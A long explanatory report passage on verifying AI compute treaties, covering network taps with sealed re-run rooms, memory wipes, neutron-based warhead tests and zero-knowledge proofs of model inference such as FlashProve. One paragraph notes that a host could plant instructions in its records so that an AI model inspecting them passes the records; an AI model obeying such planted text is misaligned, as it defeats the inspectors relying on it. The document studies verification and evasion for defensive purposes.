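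Defenders of hardware checks answer that a treaty doesn't need a chip that nobody can break. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for "tamper-evident" protection, which works like an IAEA seal and reveals a break-in without preventing it. A cheap attack on a chip still takes time and a pair of hands inside the machine. If every chip has to report with its own key, a host that wants false reports from 10,000 chips has to break into 10,000. Even if each break-in carried only a 0.1% risk of leaving visible damage or appearing on camera, the chance of at least one discovery would be

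1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

The calculation assumes that each break-in succeeds or fails independently, but a method that worked undetected on one chip might work on all of them. If inspectors accepted reports without matching each key to a particular chip, one stolen key could be enough to forge them.

Evidence of tampering that is found late still lets inspectors accuse the host of cheating, but it doesn't help a host whose secrets have already leaked. Because the device sits in the host's building, however, the host can shield it and limit its output to an indicator light or a few agreed characters, as the warhead barriers did.

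Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways to address the suspicion that one side has built in a flaw, and designers could combine them. States could review an existing open design, develop a new one together, or have each bloc supply its own copy of the critical parts. Publishing a design isn't enough, and they give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. Its method was public, but in 2007 two researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in it could have kept a secret way to predict the output. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency did this. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have the designers justify every choice to colleagues from rival states. They think reviewers could check an existing processor design mathematically, but that the enclosure probably needs a new joint design because nobody can check physical defences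 in the same way.

With duplicate parts, each bloc builds its own guarantee processor, and data leaves only if both produce the same output. The inspecting side's processor blocks a false report, and the host's blocks a leak. Neither government has to trust the other's chip, but both have to trust whatever compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting that part with two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. They think a rise in overhead from about 5% to 10% of a chip's cost would be bearable. Faults could be a bigger problem, because if each pair of processors disagreed by accident once in ten years, a site with 100,000 pairs would have about 27 shutdowns a day.

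*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a newer design for warhead inspections. The host provides the hardware that handles the secret measurement, while the firmware is supplied separately. A second set of electronics receives only the non-sensitive result and passes it to the user.

Guards and cameras can make up for weaknesses in all these designs, since an attacker who needs physical access has to get past them. But guarding every AI chip would put foreign guards or cameras in every hall, which the host had hoped the devices would make unnecessary. Guarding a few racks in one locked room, with a guard from each side at the door, would be much easier to accept.

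## Recording fingerprints of the work and re-running samples on site

The design in Cankaya's working draft would put a guarded room like this in each monitored data centre. Nobody would have to trust the AI chips or modify them. Devices on the network cables would take fingerprints of all data entering or leaving the chips. Computers in the locked room would later repeat a small random sample of the work to check whether the host had described it truthfully. He wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months using parts already on sale.

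### One request, from the cable to the verdict

A customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request goes to a data centre, where a group of AI chips generates the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

1. The request passes through a network tap on its way in, and the summary passes through it on its way out. The tap does not interpret the traffic. It cuts the stream into blocks, in which the contract may run together with another customer's recipe and an engineer's software update, and hashes each block.
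2. Only the hashes leave the site. Each side notes when a hash arrives. The tap adds no time of its own, because a rigged tap could hide a message in the last digits.
3. The host keeps the plain data, or whatever it needs to recreate them, and writes a log of which job each series of hashes belongs to. It can give the inspecting side a shorter version with labels such as "answer to a prompt" or "file download".
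4. Weeks later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the contract happens to be in one of those blocks.
5. The host sends the matching data to the sealed room, with the model and a note of how the chips ran the job. The room is in the host's own building, so neither the contract nor the weights leave the site, even in encrypted form.
6. Each side has its own computer in the room. Each computer hashes the data again and compares the result with the hash that the inspecting side has held for weeks. If they match, it runs the model on the contract again and compares the new summary with the recorded one.
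7. The computers apply the treaty's rules, for instance by checking that the model is on a list of approved ones.
8. If the computers agree, the room releases a verdict in a format that both sides accepted beforehand. When nothing is wrong, the verdict can simply list the hashes that passed.

The inspecting side learns that the host ran a permitted job and described it correctly, but not what the contract said.

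A host fails the check if it can't produce data matching a hash. If the re-run gives a different summary, the cause may be an innocent fault, so people have to investigate. If the computers produce different results from each other, there is no verdict, and people have to investigate that too.

Inspectors can check a model against an approved list by comparing hashes, but deciding whether somebody used it for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests an AI model could read the sampled records inside the room and return only a short answer. A host might then plant instructions in its records to make that model pass them. However, inspectors can recheck old records with better software, so a host that disguises a job today can't be sure the disguise will still work in two years.

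For that, the host has to keep a large archive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya wrote with four colleagues, estimates its size for a site with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every token goes out in its own message of 200 bytes, the site sends

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second,

or 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. Hard drives for that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a site, and storing the text more efficiently would shrink the archive enormously.

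### Hardware that the other side distrusts

The inspecting side would supply the tap, because a tap from the host could produce false hashes. The host would then have a rival's device reading its traffic, and would need to know that the device sends out only hashes. Cankaya proposes a fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The host puts a splitter on the cable that carries the hashes away and receives an exact copy of what the inspecting side receives. Because the host also has the original traffic, it can calculate what the hashes should be and notice anything extra.

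A rigged tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. The host therefore adds a repeater, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into fresh light at regular intervals. Because the repeater could alter the hashes, the inspecting side places a second splitter after it and compares the repeater's output with what its own tap sent.

The inspecting side's requests enter the sealed room through a one-way data diode, like those in RAND's design for secure data centres. The host also monitors that cable for light travelling the wrong way.

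Inside the room, Cankaya wants at least three computers, supplied by the host, the inspecting side and a third party. They should have different parts and software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Repeating an AI job in reasonable time takes AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vouch for, so each party divides its equipment in two. A small, simple computer holds the answer the host claims to have produced. The AI chips receive only the inputs, so they can't copy the answer and must do the calculation to match it.

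The inspecting side's computer handles the host's weights and its customers' data, and it can release nothing unless the other computers agree. But whoever rigged it could still leak data by making it fail on purpose. For example, it might give a wrong result whenever the next bit of the host's encryption key is a 1. The lack of a verdict that day would then reveal one bit of the key to the inspecting side.

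A 256-bit key would take 256 days to leak this way, with a fault on about half of them, and the host would notice long before then. The leak is faster if the room releases each verdict separately. With 3,000 verdicts a day, the choice of which one to spoil conveys

log₂(3,000) ≈ 11.6 bits,

so 23 faults would be enough for the key. The two sides could prevent this by releasing one combined verdict a day. Cankaya would also have them agree on a maximum rate of faults, above which an investigation begins. He allows almost no leakage from this room, because even a few bits could matter when the machines inside are working on weights.

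### When a hash gives away the text

Inspectors could guess the contents of a short block from its hash, just as they could guess a chip count or a map coordinate. A language model typically chooses each token from about 200,000 options. If the tap hashed each token separately, in a standard message with nothing unpredictable in it, inspectors could hash all 200,000 possible messages and identify every token by matching the hashes.

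*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates how much longer the blocks must be. A chip built for mining bitcoin can compute about 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5 × 10²⁰ in a month. That is enough to try every sequence of three tokens and many sequences of four. Real sentences are more predictable, so an attacker who tried only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each step could guess sequences of nearly seven tokens. Either putting ten tokens in each message or hashing a hundred messages together would prevent this.

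The host could also hide data in its own traffic. Each connection between two computers uses some numbers that the sender may choose freely, such as a port number from a range of about 28,000, which can carry nearly 15 bits. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* overwrites these numbers with random ones. Neither side can trust the other to choose them, so each commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. If at least one side chose at random, the result is random whatever the other chose.

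### How many jobs the inspectors have to check

If a share *p* of the recorded jobs breaks the rules, and a re-run always exposes a violation, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as it was for opening racks. With a violation in one job in a thousand and 3,000 samples, that comes to

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

| Random samples | 1% of jobs break the rules | 0.1% | 0.01% |
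|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.99% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 95% |

The total number of jobs doesn't enter the formula, so 3,000 samples work as well at a site with a billion jobs as at one with a million. If a host breaks the rules in 0.01% of its jobs, inspectors who check 3,000 jobs a day have a 26% chance of catching it on the first day and a 95% chance of catching it by the tenth. If a single proven violation could end the agreement, those odds may be enough to deter cheating.

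Random samples are much worse at catching violations that do harm in small numbers. In Cankaya's worked example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day. If a thousand of those requests were for help with a nerve agent, 3,000 random samples would have roughly a 1-in-5,700 chance of including one. Sampling therefore suits a limit on training, or a ban on running an unapproved model at scale, much better than a ban on particular uses.

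Inspectors who picked blocks at random would mostly see file downloads, because one large download can fill thousands of blocks, while a training run may send very little out of the building. The labels in the host's log let inspectors pick jobs instead, and the labels can be checked in the sealed room.

### Why a second run can give a different answer

Re-running a job proves little if an honest host's second run might give a different result, and with AI chips it often does. Chips round every number they store, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 plus 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A difference this small can change which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next, and the two answers then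 diverge.

Inspectors could accept small differences, but then a dishonest host could choose among the acceptable answers so that its choices spelled out a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* draws on earlier research to estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden message could run at

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

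At that rate, a one-terabyte model trained in secret could leave the site in 2.3 days. This is a worst case, where the host controls every answer and every chip is busy, but the leak is far larger than any other the design leaves open.

The differences between runs are less random than they look. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs of the same model on the same inputs matched to the last bit when he kept four other things the same: the type of chip, the software, the way the chips shared the work, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Two cards of the same type, rented from different companies, gave identical results. Of the four, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so a host would have to log just one extra number for each step.

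He found one exception, a routine for certain compressed models. It added partial results in whatever order they arrived, so repeating the sum could give a different result. The differences disappeared when he switched to another routine. A treaty could forbid routines that work this way.

Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts, on an ordinary processor, exactly how four types of Nvidia chip will round numbers, so the computers in the sealed room don't need the same chips as the host. He checked the whole calculation for Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion weights, but the leading models are hundreds of times larger. He has not yet made the program fast, and the paper does not cover the Huawei chips that Chinese sites increasingly use. His experiments covered running finished models, not training them.

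Exact results would help inspectors catch a host that slipped extra requests into a batch, because a different batch size usually changes the last digits. However, some neighbouring batch sizes gave the same result, and batch size stopped making a difference when a model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. A host could presumably hide some extra work in these cases.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size or the type of processor changed them. The changes were usually tiny, about one ten-millionth at full precision, but they reached 0.03 in one compressed format.

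Another approach is to fix the order of every addition in advance, whatever the chip. *Verde* (2025) includes a library that does this and gives identical results on different graphics chips. With it, large matrix multiplications, the bulk of an AI model's work, took less than 30% longer. A slowdown of that size across a whole data centre would be expensive. According to Cankaya, the company Thinking Machines lost about 20% of its speed with a related method, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims its version causes almost no slowdown. If DeepSeek is right, developers may largely solve the problem on their own, because they would have their own reasons to want repeatable results.

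*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a design that can work without an exact match. It measures how well a permitted calculation predicts each token the host sent out. The less predictable the tokens are, the more hidden data they could contain, and the parties would agree on a limit.

Even with repeatable software, some re-runs will fail by accident. If that happened once in 10,000 checks, a site with 3,000 checks a day would have about 110 false alarms a year. If inspectors ignored these alarms, a cheat could pass off real violations as accidents, but treating every alarm as a violation would wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes that engineers run the system for some time before its results count, to learn which faults are common and what causes them.

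### Work that leaves no record

Inspectors can only sample at random from what the tap recorded. A host could train a forbidden model inside the building, send nothing out, and leave no block for inspectors to pick. The host would still want to use the model eventually, so the first safeguard is to ensure that the tap is the only way for data to leave, which is the purpose of MIRI's enclosures and jammers. The other safeguards are to account for the chips' time and to wipe their memory.

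Inspectors know how much work a given number of chips can do in a day. If the records from a 10,000-chip site explain 90% of that capacity, 1,000 chips are unaccounted for. At the rate used earlier for an H100, those chips would need

10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds,

or about 290 days, to do 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 10% would take 29 days. An honest host will always have some idle chips, so the unexplained share never falls to zero. This part of the design also has little published research behind it. Cankaya says that other researchers are working on it.

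A memory wipe limits how long a hidden job can last, because a secret training run has to start again from the beginning if nothing survives the wipe. With weekly wipes, the 1,000 unexplained chips could do about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP between wipes, around a fortieth of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested a way to prove that a machine has erased its memory, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The inspector sends a short random number, which the machine uses to calculate a long series of hashes that fills its memory. The inspector then asks for the hashes at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that had kept secret data in some of that space would be missing the hashes that belonged there and would have to recalculate them in time. Amodo's processor could compute 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so the engineers designed the series to require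 at least 65,536 hash computations to recover any missing hash.

Researchers overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and all of an attached drive. They then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could do the calculations. From this they estimate that one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. This estimate comes from a corrected version of their work, because their first published figures were wrong: they had left out part of the security requirement.

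Disks are the slowest part to wipe. In a test, a drive sold as writing 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill one terabyte. A tray with 15 terabytes would need about 24 hours. Wiping only the fast memory once a week would take up 0.4% of a site's time, but wiping the disks as well would take up 14%. Operators could avoid most of this lost time by keeping the disks outside the monitored area, so that anything the chips saved had to pass through a tap.

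All the machines also have to run the wipe at the same time, since a host could otherwise move its secret data from one to another. Each machine needs a little software to run the wipe, and the wipe can't overwrite that software. Amodo expects to get the software below one gibibyte. But a site with 10,000 chips has about 2,500 machines, and a gibibyte on each adds up to 2.7 terabytes, more than enough to store a model with a trillion weights. Inspectors would have to check that the unwiped space held only the agreed software.

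### A room at each site or one shared data centre

Harack and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Simple devices in each data centre would record what the chips do, and a "mutually verified data center" would run the confidential checks. This center would be a separate, neutral building rather than a room on the host's premises.

One shared building is easier to guard than dozens of rooms, and both sides could watch its construction from the start. In a country with 40 AI data centres, each needing a room with three racks, the two sides would have to protect 120 racks from each other. But weights and customer records would have to leave the data centres for the shared building, at least in encrypted form, and a single breach there could expose several developers at once. If relations broke down while a developer's weights were inside, the developer might be unable to ensure that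 the other side erased them.

Cankaya prefers a room at each site because the data never leave the site, but he acknowledges that each extra room is another place where data could leak. He leaves open what protocol for moving data to a shared room would satisfy governments. The shared building in the Oxford report also depends on both sides verifying the same hardware and code, which the designers of warhead detectors could not achieve. Its builders could use Cankaya's arrangement of separate computers that check each other.

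### Cost

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Re-running samples takes little computing time. In his example, each chip handles 85,000 requests a day, so one chip could re-run 3,000 samples in less than an hour.

The sealed room costs more. Its three racks come to $12 million at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million each. That is about 2% of the $556 million value of the racks at a 139-rack site, which is within the upper limit but above the ideal. At a site ten times larger, it is 0.2%. Guards, the archive and the enclosures are extra. The price of the taps depends on how much traffic the cables carry besides prompts and answers, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

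Monitoring training would cost more than monitoring chatbots. Chips that serve customers can work in groups of a few hundred, with a tap at the edge of each group. For a large training run, inspectors would have to place taps at the edge of the whole cluster or on the fast links inside it. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the light on those links without disrupting them.

### What engineers have built

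Copying network traffic is routine. For example, the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Doing this between rivals who both expect sabotage is harder, and nobody has built a system for it.

The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* exists as a Python simulation that handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Its designers note that other researchers have cleaned traffic at that speed on a programmable switch, and they expect the purpose-built version to be mainly an engineering task. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, reports that two groups have built prototypes with physical taps, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026.

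The same work found that limits on the speed of the links can separate training from serving customers, as Scher and Thiergart had proposed. To enforce such a limit, inspectors record only how much data passes and how fast, so this method is simpler and less intrusive than a tap. But they can't use it to identify which model is running.

Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. He doesn't yet know how the two sides would install and power the equipment without giving someone a chance to tamper with it. There is also no agreed way for a device to raise an alarm that a hostile state couldn't block or imitate. A cheating state could build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret, so he wants friendly experts to attack it first. Amodo has divided the engineering into 17 workstreams and rated only four as active. A first demonstration could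 use one AI server, one tap and one server to check the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that developing a demonstration tap would cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months.

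## Proving a claim without revealing the secret behind it

Even in Cankaya's sealed room, the host has to load its weights into a computer that a rival supplied. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could keep the weights on its own machines and send out only the proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. According to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s. Physicists have devised a version for nuclear warheads that is easier to follow because it needs no computer.

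### A warhead test with a flat result

An information barrier measures a warhead's secret properties and then relies on electronics to keep the results hidden. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this makes the equipment more complex and harder for either side to check. They wanted an instrument that never records the secret.

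The test compares a warhead waiting to be dismantled with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, for instance because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. A machine fires neutrons through each one at a set of detectors on the far side. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior. The detectors hold a gel in which each detected neutron leaves a visible bubble, and they contain no electronics. Before the test, the host secretly fills them with bubbles in the opposite pattern to the one it expects, like a photographic negative.

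Suppose there are three detectors and the host aims for 100 bubbles in each.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the host puts in beforehand | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Bubbles added by a genuine warhead | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bubbles added by a fake | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Total for the fake | 100 | 120 | 100 |

The inspectors see only the totals. A genuine warhead gives a total of 100 everywhere, as the inspectors knew it would, so they learn nothing about its design. The fake lets too many neutrons through in the middle, so the totals there exceed 100.

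A dishonest host could prepare a second set of detectors to suit the fake, with 70, 10 and 50 bubbles. The inspectors therefore decide at random which set goes behind which object. If they happen to put the rigged set behind the fake, everything reads 100 and the host gets away with it. If they put it behind the reference warhead, the totals are 100, 80 and 100, and the fake fails too. The host has an even chance of escaping each round, so over five rounds with fresh detectors the chance of catching it is

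1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%.

Glaser (2015) describes this as 95% confidence after the fifth round.

Real neutrons arrive at random, so counts vary between tests, and the amount of variation could reveal the secret. A count that averages 30 varies by about √30, or 5.5, while one that averages 70 varies by about 8.4. If the host always put in exactly 70 bubbles, inspectors who repeated the test could work out the warhead's contribution from how much the total varied. The host therefore has to vary the number it puts in, as if those bubbles had also come from random neutrons. The total then averages 100 and varies by about 10, whatever is inside the warhead.

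This variation also hides small differences between a fake and a real warhead, so the inspectors need large counts. In the simulations Glaser presented, the maximum count was 5,000 per detector, where the typical variation is about 71, or 1.4%. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) calculated that the test could distinguish well between an intact warhead and one with material removed.

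### Metal cubes in place of warheads

Glaser and Goldston planned to try the system on a stand-in for a warhead, according to *Nuclear Science* in Princeton Alumni Weekly. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues published a laboratory experiment in Nature Communications that compared arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Cosmos reported that the experiment showed scientists could compare objects without revealing sensitive information. A group at MIT later tested a related method that uses gamma rays, with depleted uranium in the "genuine" object and lead in the fake. These experiments support the physics, but neither involved a classified object or a host trying to cheat.

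The test shows only that two objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass. An honest host also has to line the objects up precisely, because a warhead a few millimetres out of place would give uneven totals around its edges and reveal part of its outline.

*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, points out that the proposal includes both a procedure and physical equipment. The mathematics covers only the procedure, so both sides would still have to check the neutron source and the detectors, though a tube of gel is much easier to examine than a computer chip.

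No treaty appears to have used the method. The American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* said in 2015 that there had been little progress since the original paper, and little need for it. New START let inspectors count covered warheads without proof that any of them was real. The method's lack of use is therefore better evidence of what governments have agreed to limit than of whether it works.

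### How to check a calculation without repeating it

For an AI model, the secret is the weights, and the statement to be proved might be "the model we registered with you gave this reply to this prompt". Proofs of such statements are practical because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and in 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the results of such multiplications.

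Take one table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and another with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the host claims that the last number is 51. The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to combine each row into a single number:

- The second table gives 5×3 + 6×2 = 27 and 7×3 + 8×2 = 37.
- Multiplying the first table by these gives 1×27 + 2×37 = 101 and 3×27 + 4×37 = 229.
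- The claimed product gives 19×3 + 22×2 = 101 and 43×3 + 51×2 = 231.

Since 229 and 231 differ, the claim is false. Multiplying tables of 10,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes 10¹² individual multiplications, while the check takes 3 × 10⁸, about 3,300 times fewer.

Freivalds's checker sees all the numbers, whereas a zero-knowledge system runs a more elaborate version of the check on numbers that stay secret. First the host expands the weights into a longer, redundant list, so that changing one weight changes much of the list, and mixes in random numbers to hide the weights. It then hashes the list and hands over the result as a commitment. For each proof, the host reveals only a few randomly chosen entries, which are meaningless by themselves because of the random numbers mixed in. The host's software derives the choice of entries from a hash of everything it has already committed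 to, so it can't pick convenient ones and nobody needs to be present to choose them.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released the best-known system of this kind, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

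The host first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5-megabyte file for anyone checking its proofs. After that, a single H100 chip can process about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor takes 17 to 21 seconds to check it. The host needs a new commitment after about 16 million requests, presumably because each proof uses up some of the masking that hides the weights.

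Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the same model with vLLM, a common program for serving AI models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper on a rival design, says that this baseline includes only the time vLLM takes to read the prompt. Writing a reply takes additional time, so proving would take a smaller multiple of the total chip time needed to serve a customer.

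If the host proves one request in 10,000, the extra cost on this baseline is

72 ÷ 10,000 = 0.72%,

or 0.94% at the heaviest load. Proving one request in 100 would add 72%, and proving all of them would add 7,200%. That makes universal proof unaffordable for now, but an inspection doesn't need it. The 3,000 random samples a day that would expose a violation in one job in a thousand would keep one H100 busy for

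3,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 28,000 seconds,

or just under eight hours. As with re-runs in a sealed room, the host would have to commit to its records before learning which requests the inspectors had picked.

The host can run its own proving software and the inspecting side its own checking software. Neither has to connect a rival's device to its machines for this step, which avoids the problem that defeated the designers of warhead detectors. The two sides would still need something like a network tap to confirm that the replies in the proofs are the ones that left the data centre.

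### Proving the model that customers actually use

FlashProve is far from ready for this. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, says there are no plans to use it at Anthropic or elsewhere. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "intermediate progress". It handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, too few for most long documents or extended conversations, and by default a proof covers only one generated token, the model's top choice at the end of that text.

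A more serious problem is that the proof covers a slightly different model. AI chips round numbers during calculations, but FlashProve requires exact whole numbers, so its designers converted Llama 4 Maverick into a version that uses only integers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared this version with 192 stored replies from ordinary software and found that none matched its top choice at every token.

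That result is less surprising than it sounds. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, cites FlashProve's own measurements, in which the integer version's top choice differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout with a probability of

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09%.

A host could use a looser rule that accepts tokens close to the top choice, and Ticong reports that checking every token this way took no measurable extra time. But the looser the rule, the more easily a similar, unapproved model could pass. Alternatively, the host could serve customers the integer version, so that the proof and the reply come from the same calculation.

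Solberg's own system, Sable, takes that approach. It covers whole replies and texts of up to 16,384 tokens. On one workstation chip, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion weights. Solberg also wrote software to serve the integer version, which runs at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once. The integer version is a little less accurate and chooses the same token as the original model 86.3% of the time.

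Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, so he recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public. An AI developer could not use it to keep its weights secret from foreign inspectors until the proofs are made zero-knowledge.

Song wants to leave the serving software unchanged and prove that each sampled piece of the work was correct to within normal rounding error. His default settings are meant to catch wholesale substitution of a cheaper model, so a provider could skip just under half of the computing in every reply and still pass. Tighter settings need more samples and more computing. In his test on a model with only 0.6 billion weights, proving one reply took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as producing it.

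### How fast the cost has fallen

*TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days, and checking it another 18 days. That is 16 or 17 minutes of proving per token, so the estimate apparently assumed a separate proof for each token. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) had reported that zkLLM, an earlier system, took about 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens.

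| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 0.02 |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (about 17 billion per token) | 110 |

The zkLLM figure uses Song's more exact time of 803 seconds. The VerInf figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic as saying that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the model FlashProve used. The systems ran on different hardware, and Sable's speed is close to FlashProve's after adjusting for the number of weights each token uses. Even so, the progress since 2024 is large. Infobae also mentions a company, Attestable, that claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model but hasn't published its code.

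### Proving how a model was trained

Verifying a cap on training runs requires proving a different statement, such as "we trained this model from scratch with less than 10²⁵ FLOP". Researchers have made much less progress on proofs of this kind. In 2024 a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove that a single training step had been done correctly, for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. A leading language model may have 100,000 times as many weights and need many steps.

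Suppose that somebody brought the cost of proving training down to 72 times the cost of the training itself. A run that occupied 10,000 chips for 29 days would then need

72 × 29 days ≈ 2,090 days,

or almost six years on the same chips. Proving a random 0.1% of the steps would add only 7%, or about two days. But the host would have to commit to the weights after every step, so that each step provably began where the last one ended. For a model with a trillion weights, that means hashing two terabytes a step. The host would also have to keep enough saved copies to recreate whichever steps the inspectors picked.

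Training spread over thousands of chips also has the rounding problem, so every developer would have to fix the order of its additions or agree on a tolerance. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative fallback until they mature, which seems right for training. Proofs for checking a finished model's replies may mature sooner than he expected.

### Work that a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the calculation that the host submits, not work done on a second cluster or by the same chips overnight. Song adds that a proof shows the provider has a complete record of the right calculation, but not which chip performed it. The host could have produced that record at another site, so inspectors would still need to count chips, account for how the chips were used over time, and look for hidden buildings.

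Proofs could even make it harder to account for the chips' time. Song cites the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showed that a model can look large while most of its hidden weights are zeros or follow a pattern that makes the arithmetic trivial. A host could declare that a hall had spent all day running a model with a trillion weights, prove that the model produced every reply, and use the chips for a forbidden training run in the time saved. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as power readings, that the chips had done the declared work.

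The proof also identifies a model without showing whether it is safe. Evaluators have to test the model first, and if they miss a dangerous ability, every later proof will still be valid. They could ask for proofs with the answers to their test questions, and inspectors could later check customers' replies against the same cryptographic commitment. Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could use such proofs to require a company to serve only approved models, without seeing its weights or hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a programme on AI verification from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions Anthropic's earlier pledge to develop a way of signing outputs so that people could trace them to one set of weights.

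FlashProve hides the weights, but anyone who checks a proof needs the prompt and the reply. In an inspection of a hospital's AI system, the inspecting side would therefore see patients' records. Inspectors could submit their own questions instead, but a host that recognised those questions could answer them with the approved model and use another model for everyone else.

It would be better to prove that the text behind one of the tap's hashes came from an approved model while also keeping the text secret. Solberg has built part of this, a way to prove that a hash was calculated correctly. It takes 2.8 microseconds for each 64 bytes, or about 0.3 milliseconds for a six-kilobyte reply, excluding one component he hasn't timed. Nobody appears to have combined this with a zero-knowledge proof of a large model's reply.

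### Trusting the software and the mathematics

The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean and a fast one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test. But Anthropic warns, according to Help Net Security, that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not describe exactly the same system. The proving software, which handles the secret weights, has no formal guarantee, so a bug there might expose a host's weights even if the mathematics is sound.

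Lean can't check whether the formal statement being proved matches the intended claim. Succinct, a company that makes proof systems, says in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that somebody still has to compare the two by hand, which can mean reading a thousand lines for a full protocol. Experts from two rival states could do this separately, and it would be far less work than examining an AI chip.

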